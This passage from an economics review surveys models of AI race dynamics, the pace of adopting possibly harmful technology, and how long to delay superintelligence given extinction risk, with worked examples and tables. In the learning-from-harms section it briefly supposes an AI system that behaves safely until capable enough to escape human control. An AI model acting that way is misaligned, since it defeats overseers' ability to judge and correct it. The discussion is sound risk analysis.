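With public information, each state gives up safety until the better chance of winning is no longer worth the added danger. At that point, the leader's choice satisfies

leader's safety − (1 − e) × laggard's safety = 1 / (m × laggard's chance of winning).

The left side is how much more the leader values winning than losing. When the laggard has little chance of winning, the right side is large, and the leader can be careful. The laggard's choice follows the same formula with the roles reversed.

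Take m = 5 and e = 0.9, and suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.3. Solving the two equations gives a safety level of 0.99 for the leader and 0.35 for the laggard. The leader's performance is 1.2 − 0.99 = 0.21 and the laggard's is −0.05, so the leader wins 79 percent of the time. The probability of disaster is

1 − (0.79 × 0.99 + 0.21 × 0.35) = 0.15.

Most of this danger comes from the cases in which the careless laggard gets lucky.

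If the laggard's capability rises to 1.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.48 and the laggard's safety rises slightly to 0.42. The leader wins 54 percent of the time, and the probability of disaster is 55 percent.

The table also includes results for a fully decisive race, where the formulas are simpler. If each state in such a race knows only its own capability, the leader chooses 1.2 / (1 + e) = 0.63 in both cases, because it cannot tell how close its rival is.

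| Capabilities | Public, m = 5 | Public, fully decisive | Private, fully decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 15% | 0% | 37% |
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 55% | 89% | 37% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore lower or raise the danger. If states discover a wide gap, they compete less, and in the fully decisive race the danger disappears. But they cut their precautions drastically when the gap turns out to be narrow, and the danger more than doubles. Whether openness is safer on average depends on how common close races are and how strongly states react to them.

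### Where the Armstrong result reverses

Armstrong and colleagues warned that rivals who know more about each other can be more dangerous. Emery and colleagues attribute this result to the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and e is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6.

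States react less to a close rival when the race is less decisive. In the narrow case above, lowering m from infinity to 5 reduces the danger from 89 to 55 percent, because a tiny sacrifice of safety no longer decides the race. As m falls, states with private information become cautious more slowly. A weak state doesn't know that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. Weak, careless states also win more often when the race is less decisive. This increases the danger under both kinds of information, but under public information the extra caution outweighs it over most of the range.

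The differences in this example are small. Emery and colleagues calculate an average safety level of 0.69 with public information and 0.64 with private information when m is 4. When m is 7, the order reverses, with 0.53 for public and 0.55 for private. These two calculations are their entire proof that the ranking depends on decisiveness, and they do not show that the switch happens near m = 6 for other values of enmity or capability.

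When m is 6 and two states are equally capable, a state that abandons all its precautions beats one that keeps them all 99.8 percent of the time. Public information can therefore be safer even in races that reward recklessness quite strongly. But nobody has estimated m for AI development, so governments cannot use the model to determine which side of the threshold they are on.

In the original Armstrong model, the ranking depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary, as well as on decisiveness. With the values in this example, the model's formulas give the same probability of disaster, about 49 percent, for public and private information. When states do not know even their own capability, the race is at least as safe as with private information at every level of decisiveness.

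Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If overall safety depends partly on the loser, each state receives less of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to rely on the other's. Weak states, which tend to take less care, also have more effect on overall safety. With the same values as before, the probability of disaster in a fully decisive race without information rises from 20 percent if only the winner's safety counts to 56 percent if both states' safety counts equally. This change increases the danger in all three information cases but doesn't cause the reversal of the Armstrong result.

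### Disclosure and the size of a lead

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example for each combination of gap and information. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race and led the United States to speed up its satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to compete.

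These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. Soviet boasts encouraged a false belief in the missile race, whereas states in the model are uncertain but not deceived. Building a larger arsenal is also different from designing something less carefully. Finally, the four cases differ in many ways besides information.

The model supports disclosure more strongly when the route to a technology is uncertain than when states know they are close to it. It also implies that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress are dangerous, because states that believe them will think the race is more decisive than it is. The missile case suggests that a credible disclosure can calm a rival that overestimates how far behind it is.

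However, the comparison between public and private information averages over many possible pairs of states, so it applies to a rule that states adopt before they know how close they are. A government that already knows its rival is just behind would increase the danger by saying so, at least in this model. States can also choose what to reveal, but Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that to future work. If only states with large leads published their capabilities, rivals might take silence as a sign that the race was close.

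The two models differ on whether narrowing a lead increases danger. In Emery-Xu's model, moving the laggard from 0.3 to 1.1 raises the danger from 15 to 55 percent. In Stafford's, helping a hostile laggard catch up can reduce the danger, because catching up includes learning to use older technology more safely and because either state may hope to win later without taking a risk. In Emery-Xu's, greater capability makes a state faster, and the state can become safer only by giving up some of that speed. Technical help that includes safety knowledge is closer to catching up in Stafford's model than a transfer of computing power alone is.

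In Stafford and colleagues' model, a partial catch-up can be the worst outcome, because a weak laggard may give up but one just capable enough to win may gamble. They note that outsiders could help the leader move further ahead until the laggard gives up, but they prefer reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying. They use the model mainly to identify dangerous moments. Exchanging knowledge for a promise of restraint is a separate idea that depends on an enforceable agreement.

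### When a state is not one actor

In both models, each state has a single level of knowledge, a single attitude to its rival and complete control over what it deploys. The history that Stafford and colleagues recount includes a case that shows what these assumptions can miss. President Eisenhower secretly allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded, knowing that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish, so the danger depended on many officers' decisions as well as his own.

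In AI, companies also compete with one another inside the same country. A government may want to wait while its companies keep racing, or it may know less about their unreleased systems than they do. If it knows less, a state may appear to have private information about its own progress while the officials making the decision have close to none. Disclosing a company's progress to a foreign government might also reveal it to the company's domestic competitors, an effect neither model includes.

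Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for one political difference between states, in how much they value avoiding a disaster. They suggest that democracies may care more about casualties than autocracies do. In the model, a state that cares less takes more risks, and its more careful rival responds by cutting its own precautions. But each government still has a single set of preferences, so the model cannot represent a dispute between a safety agency and an army, or show whether a promise of restraint would survive a change of leader.

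## Slowing adoption while harms are still being learned

Even a society with no rival has to decide how quickly to adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* for a technology that every sector could use, such as generative AI. They find that adoption should start slowly and usually accelerate, and that unregulated firms adopt too soon.

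### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology would add 10 to a sector's output in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it turns out to be harmful at the end of the first period, whether or not anybody is using it. A sector that has already adopted it then has an even chance of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers a net loss of D in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the two choices are worth

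adopt at once: 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × D = 18 − 0.1 × D

wait one period: 0.8 × 10 = 8.

A sector should therefore adopt at once if D is below 100. If D is 150, adopting at once is worth 3, which is better than never using the technology, but waiting is worth 8. The difference of 5 is the value of waiting for information.

Now suppose the technology doubles in quality by the second period, which doubles both the benefit and the loss. Adopting at once is worth 26 − 0.2 × D and waiting is worth 16, so only sectors with D below 50 should adopt at once. A sector with D of 60 should now wait, although it should have adopted the slower-growing technology immediately. Waiting gives up only the first period's benefit, which is still 10, and avoids a loss that is twice as large.

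### Many sectors and a falling hazard

In the full model, every sector starts with an old technology, whose quality Q_O grows at rate g_O, and can switch to a new one, whose quality Q_N grows at a faster rate g_N. The equations below set a sector's output equal to the quality of its technology, as the paper's numerical example does.

Society assigns probability μ to a disaster, after which the new technology does damage of δ × Q_N a year in each sector that uses it, where δ varies by sector. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at rate λ. Each sector then has probability η of being stuck with the new technology, and otherwise returns to the old one.

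While no disaster occurs, society becomes more confident that none is coming. Bayes' rule gives

rate of change of μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

The hazard of a disaster is μ × λ, where μ is the current probability that the technology can cause one and λ is the yearly rate at which it would occur if so. If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05 a year, the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent and the hazard to about 0.4 percent a year.

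A social planner switches a sector to the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the hazard multiplied by the chance of being stuck and by the value a stuck sector would lose from then on. The discount rate ρ exceeds both growth rates, so dividing a yearly loss by ρ minus its growth rate gives its present value. The rule applies when δ is at least 1, meaning damage cancels all the new technology's output and society wants to switch back.

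Solving for δ gives the highest level of damage at which a sector should adopt:

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − Q_O/Q_N) / (μ × λ × η) − (Q_O/Q_N) / (ρ − g_O)].

L rises as μ falls and as the new technology's lead over the old one grows, so the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others follow. Because μ is in the denominator, each further fall in μ raises L by more than the last, which is why adoption typically accelerates. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that L accelerates whenever the new technology's growth advantage is below a certain limit, and that this limit rises without bound over time. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that learning can instead slow adoption in its later stages if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology rather than in how much damage it could do.

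### How slow, and why faster growth can mean more delay

The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), illustrates the model with a discount rate of 4 percent, an old technology growing at 2 percent and an even chance of being stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. If no disaster occurs, the formula for L gives this path.

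| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster-growing technology is more useful early on, so the first sectors adopt it sooner. Later, its growth increases the possible damage. At a growth rate of 2.6 percent, permanent damage has a present value of 1 / 0.014, or 71 times its current yearly amount. At 3.8 percent, the multiple is 500. Delaying adoption also gives up relatively little when most of the technology's value lies far in the future.

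These figures are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman set the 20 percent starting probability by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. It does not measure the sectoral damage in the model. The comparison between growth rates also depends heavily on the discount rate. If that rate is 5 percent instead of 4 and everything else is unchanged, the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster-growing technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order found at 4 percent.

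The reason to delay a faster-growing technology also disappears if damage does not grow with quality. The appendix shows that if the damage is fixed, faster growth always calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that damage from AI is more likely to grow with capability, because a model that writes better also produces more convincing disinformation.

### Why firms adopt too soon

Part of the damage a firm causes is an externality. In the two-period example, suppose a social media platform could cause a net social loss of 150 through disinformation but would bear only 10 of it. Adopting at once is worth 17 to the platform and waiting is worth 8, so it adopts, and society gets 3 instead of the 8 it would get from waiting.

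A Pigouvian tax of 0.2 × 0.5 × 140 = 14 would correct this. In the full model, with γ as the firm's own damage, the corresponding tax is

μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N).

Better technology pushes this tax up and growing confidence pushes it down. It eventually falls to zero if λ is greater than g_N.

The right tax differs between sectors. For example, a factory and a platform may both be deciding when to adopt a technology. The factory could cause a net social loss of 60 and would bear 50 of it. It should adopt at once, while the platform should wait. But the factory expects to lose 5 by adopting early and the platform only 1, so a uniform tax discourages the factory first. A tax of 7 stops the factory but not the platform, and any tax high enough to stop the platform stops both.

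Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, when sectors differ only in damage, a uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors rank in the same order by private damage as by social damage. Separate taxes for each sector can always produce that outcome, but the regulator needs detailed knowledge of the damage in each one.

### Sandboxes

The paper proposes a "regulatory sandbox" as an alternative. Sectors whose possible social damage is below a threshold may adopt freely, and the others must wait until a set date. This lets the regulator change the order of adoption. In the example, the regulator would let the factory adopt and make the platform wait one period.

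| Policy in the first period | Who adopts at once | Combined value to society |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | Both | 15 |
| Uniform tax of 7 | Platform only | 11 |
| Uniform tax of 9.5 | Neither | 16 |
| Sandbox | Factory only | 20 |

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox of this kind improves on no regulation whenever firms bear less than the full damage. If the sectors most dangerous to society face the least damage themselves, a sandbox does at least as well as any uniform tax. Combining the two is generally better than either alone, because the tax can still delay adoption by different amounts across sectors within each group.

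Actual sandboxes usually work differently, by relaxing existing rules for chosen participants. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority described its sandbox as a "safe space" where businesses can test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences (Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation*, 2024). Utah's AI office can grant temporary waivers of specific laws (Foundation for American Innovation, *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*). The benefit in Acemoglu and Lensman's model comes from temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors, so their result is not evidence for waivers alone.

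### If only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this assumption partly as a simplification and partly by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Joshua Gans challenges the assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which considers harms that appear only when people use the technology, so that society learns nothing about them by waiting.

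In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a harm during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 35 percent chance that AI is harmful and also causes damage of 30 per period. The expected value of full adoption is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 per period, so a society that could not learn whether AI is harmful would never adopt it.

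If society can learn by using AI and can later withdraw it, society should adopt AI fully at once. It expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. In the second, it stops using AI if AI is harmful and gains 10 if AI is safe. The probability that AI is safe is 0.65, so the second period is worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 and the total is 6. Waiting is worth nothing because society would be just as uncertain in the second period.

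The table compares this with learning through laboratory tests that need no adoption, and with adoption that society cannot reverse. For simplicity, the tests always detect harm by the end of the first period. Each figure is the total expected value over both periods, without discounting.

| First-period adoption | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory tests, reversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
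|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1 | 6.25 | 2.75 |
| Full | 6 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

If society learns about the harm from laboratory tests, it is best to wait, whether or not adoption is reversible. If it learns by use, it is best to adopt everything when adoption is reversible and about half when it is not. A partial trial gives society a chance to discover the harm while limiting how much of the economy would be stuck with it.

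The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether society can learn without using the technology. Gans also finds reasons for caution. In the example, if the probability of harm is 30 percent, AI is worth adopting even without learning. But if adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning by use lowers the best first-period adoption level from 100 to 58 percent.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans notes that regulators already test drugs, buildings and many physical products before people use them. Tests work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A school might learn only after years of use whether AI discourages students or gives them better ways to study. A social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test might change behaviour once millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society may learn from early adoption,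 and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### A speed limit when the regulator knows less than the firm

A regulator may not know what a developer has discovered or how much the developer will learn from further use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask which policy works best under this uncertainty. Their model includes learning from use and from the passage of time. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot later scale it back. Society gains from a larger scale if the technology is beneficial and loses if it is harmful. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks because it captures extra gains or escapes some of the harm.

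The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or bans. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It adjusts later caps as it learns more. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it.

They prove in their first theorem that no policy has a higher worst-case guarantee than this speed limit. A policy's guarantee is the lowest expected outcome for society across all the ways the firm might learn. The result still holds if the regulator is also unsure how much more willing the firm is to take risks.

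The proof starts from the possibility that the firm knows only what the regulator knows. In that case, no policy can do better for society than the path the regulator would choose, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always does at least as well as that path. If the firm goes up to the cap, it follows the regulator's path. If it stays below the cap, it does so because it sees a reason for caution, and society also benefits from the slower pace because it is more cautious than the firm.

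The drawback of robustness is that if the firm privately learns that the technology is safe, the cap still holds it back until the regulator learns this too. The theorem does not show that a speed limit gives the best result on average or in the most likely case.

Their second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and is time-consistent. Time-consistent means that the regulator could never switch to another policy that would do at least as well in every case it considers possible and better in some. The regulator therefore does not have to commit to the policy in advance.

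The theorems do not specify the level of the cap. To calculate it, a regulator needs to estimate the benefits and dangers and understand how its own information will develop. It also has to observe the technology's scale and enforce the limit. The model has a single firm, so it does not show how a speed limit would affect competitors. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

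### Harms that a society can learn from

These models suit harms that appear early, at a limited scale, and leave society able to respond. Biased hiring tools, unreliable medical advice and AI-assisted fraud are good candidates. A problem can appear at a few hospitals or banks before the whole sector depends on the same system, and a regulator can then stop others from adopting it.

Some of the harms that Acemoglu and Lensman list fit their model less well. Mass unemployment would come from wide adoption, so a small trial might not reveal it. The model also assumes that damage occurs only in sectors that use the technology, but criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never adopted it. Slowing the hospital's adoption would not prevent this, so a limit would have to restrict the attackers' access.

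A disaster that gives no warning at small scale is a much worse fit. An AI system might behave safely until it became capable enough to escape human control, so years of safe use would be little evidence of how it would behave beyond that point. Suppose that half of the 20 percent starting probability in Acemoglu and Lensman's example comes from dangers of this kind. After 20 years without a disaster, the total probability would be 15 percent instead of 8. While systems remained short of the dangerous level, it would never fall below 11 percent, however many more years passed without a disaster.

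Developers may also read too much into a good record. In a 2025 version of their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a developer that becomes slightly more confident each time nothing goes wrong, until it is confident enough to continue even though society, holding the same beliefs, would want to stop. They argue that this pattern arises naturally when harms are sudden and extreme, as in a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, and show that without a hard cap the loss to society can be arbitrarily large. A cap prevents the developer from continuing on weak evidence, but the regulator still needs other evidence before it can safely raise the cap.

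Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not cover extinction, because it would leave nobody to switch back to the old technology. Their model also assumes that the new technology keeps improving at the same rate however few sectors use it. Slowing adoption therefore does nothing about dangers that arise during development, such as a company losing control of a system it has not yet released.

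## How long to wait when the risk is extinction

Extinction is irreversible, so a planner has to decide in advance how much risk the benefits are worth and whether waiting would reduce that risk. Under common assumptions about how people value wealth, faster growth justifies only a small risk of extinction, while much longer lives can justify a very large one.

### Growth against a chance of extinction

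*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) analyzes when a society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the main example of the working paper, Jones (2023) assumes that the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and adds a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use.

He compares the two by measuring the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so this value, v, is about 6. Another year of AI use brings a gain of g, the growth rate, and an expected loss of δ × v, where δ is the yearly chance of extinction. At the start the gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption and the loss is 0.01 × 6, or 6 percent, so the society should use the AI. As people become richer, v rises, and the society should stop when v reaches g / δ, which here is 10.

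How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula,

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1.

A higher γ means more curvature. The constant ū makes living better than dying, which has a utility of zero. If today's consumption is 1 and today's v is 6, the value of a year of life is

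v = 6 + ln c when γ = 1, and v = 7c − 1 when γ = 2.

With γ at 1, v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ at 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent. The society stops after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent probability of extinction. Utility here is 7 − 1/c, so it can never exceed 7, and it is already 6 today.

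If the chance of extinction is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the cost at the start is 12 percent of consumption and the society should never use the AI, for any of these curvatures. Jones describes both percentages as "completely made up". *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) adds a pause for safety work to the model. A 2025 correction reported that the original code had missed some cases in which a pause was optimal.

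### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single chance of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and people die at a rate of 1 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The planner discounts the future by another 1 percent a year. With γ at 2, the value of the future is

without AI: 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

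with 10 percent growth: 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.

The largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption would only remove the subtracted term, raising the value of the future to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the 0.02 becomes 0.015 and the value of the future rises to 458. The acceptable risk is then 29 percent. Almost all of this comes from the longer lives, because halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26 percent. Growth can only push each year's utility closer to its limit of 7, while a lower death rate adds years.

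| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Caring more about the future can make the planner either more or less cautious. Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points in the case with infinite consumption. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the extra years of life also count for more.

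These results rely on adding up years of life. Jones shows that a planner who does this without discounting would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. The planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

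### Paying for a lower risk

A society can also try to reduce the danger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI development will continue and asks what share of GDP, s, should go to making it safer. The answer satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if he gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about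 0.3 percent.

His baseline calculation, in a draft from March 2025, recommends spending much more, 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years. That figure looks too high on the draft's own assumptions, under which spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. If a remaining life is worth about $6.8 million after ageing and discounting, that reduction is worth $17,000 per person, far less than the $56,000 that the average person consumes in a year. The draft appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years.

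More effective safety work could still justify large spending. By the same valuation, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $6,800 per person, about 12 percent of a year's consumption. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of people in the distant future.

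### When faster growth lowers the risk

In Jones's models, a society that declines to use AI faces no danger of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, standing still is dangerous too. Their argument for moving quickly through risky levels of technology holds even if society spends nothing on safety. They add a second effect that depends on such spending. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard may then rise with technology at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

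In Jones's formula, with γ at 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 times annual consumption. A planner would then give up more than twice as large a share of consumption to avoid the same risk.

This works only if someone spends roughly as the planner would and the spending reduces the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth can increase total risk if policy fails badly enough. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one commenter argued that states may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also concerns faster progress in every sector at once, so it doesn't support speeding up AI capabilities while safety research and the rest of the economy stay where they are.

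Step risk can limit the best speed. Suppose that crossing a dangerous stretch at normal speed adds 0.04 of state hazard and 0.01 of step hazard, for a total of 0.05. If step hazard per year rises with the square of speed, going twice as fast halves the state hazard to 0.02 and doubles the step hazard to 0.02, so the total falls to 0.04. At four times normal speed, the total is back to 0.05. In a passage quoted by 2PM, the December 2025 version of the paper concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate may be finite in such cases but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

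A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises the case in which risk is low today and a high peak lies ahead, where stagnation might be better. For instance, if the risk of extinction is 0.01 percent a year today and crossing the peak carries a 20 percent risk, stagnation would take more than 2,200 years to accumulate the same risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider whether a catastrophe ever happens, so over a long enough period crossing the peak is still safer, provided that the world is safe afterwards. A planner who discounts the distant future could reasonably prefer stagnation.

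### Two life expectancies

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now. He assumes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would cure ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

In his simplest case, people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability p, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

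(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 97 percent.

The result depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Valuing later years less also lowers the break-even risk, but only from 97 to about 93 percent at the curvature Bostrom takes from health economics.

Bostrom warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and trying to change it can have other effects. The 97 percent figure also rests on an artificial comparison between launching now and never launching, which leaves out the option of launching later, when the system may be safer.

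### Waiting for a safer launch

To include that option, let safety work reduce p at a proportional rate r a year, while people die at a rate m of 0.025 a year. Let V₀ be the value of life if nobody ever launches and V₁ its value after a successful launch, which here are 40 and 1,400 years. Bostrom's solution is equivalent to waiting as long as

r × p × V₁ > m × [(1 − p) × V₁ − V₀].

The left side is the risk that a year of waiting removes, multiplied by the life it would have destroyed. The square brackets on the right contain the expected gain from launching, and m is the share of people who die each year before they can enjoy it. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

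p = m × (1 − V₀/V₁) / (m + r).

Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, which makes r about 0.105. The rule is to launch when the risk reaches 18.6 percent, after 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start will have died by then, but a person's overall chance of living to see a successful launch is 64 percent, compared with 50 percent if the launch is immediate.

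The table gives the waiting time in years for other cases. The last column adds a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 29.1 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Waits are longest when safety progress is moderately fast or the initial risk is very high. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress may not be worth waiting for.

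In the formula, the discount rate is added to m and also reduces V₀ and V₁. Discounting lengthens the wait in this table because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring. It can shorten the wait if superintelligence also makes life better, because an impatient person dislikes postponing the better life. With a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, and life after launch twice as good as now, the best wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best wait with discounting would still be 3.6 years, since a failed launch would forfeit that life.

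### Quickly to capability, then a pause

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months after the system becomes available, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

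Suppose the risk is 40 percent when the system first exists, with the same 3 percent discount rate and doubled quality of life. The risk at which to launch then depends on the rate of progress.

| Time since the system became available | Yearly fall in risk | Risk during this stage | Launch if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 90% | 40% to 20% | 1.7% |
| Next year | 50% | 20% to 10% | 5.3% |
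| Afterwards | 10% | 10% and falling | 24.7% |

The developers should wait through the first two stages and launch after 1.3 years, when progress slows. Waiting longer for the remaining 10 percent to fall would do more harm than good. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is similarly short, from a few months to a few years.

If the decision-maker can also choose how quickly to reach the capable system, it is often best to get there sooner than planned, because this brings forward the period when safety work is most productive. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

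In a further version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it as they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Even crude tests help, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom's own earlier work gave those generations great weight. Bostrom leaves counting them for future work, but it can completely change how long we should wait.

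If what matters is humanity's long-term future, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation before the launch, rather than the deaths of individuals in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. With no discounting, the same rule gives a wait of at least 38 years, compared with 9 years at the 2.5 percent annual rate at which individuals die. The 38 years is a minimum because it assumes that a future without superintelligence would be worth nothing.

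Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects most would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives. He says young people may want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake and old people a later one for their grandchildren's, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That argument does not address consent or concern for people not yet born.

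Haggstrom points out that Bostrom's model sometimes recommends launching immediately even when the risk of extinction is 95 percent. In the undiscounted version, this happens only if safety work lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year. Even then, launching is best only because the model gives no value to the future generations that extinction would prevent.

### Unequal gains

An average life expectancy hides large differences between people. With a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a person with 10 years left to live would do best with a launch in about four months, while a person with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years. People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier launch.

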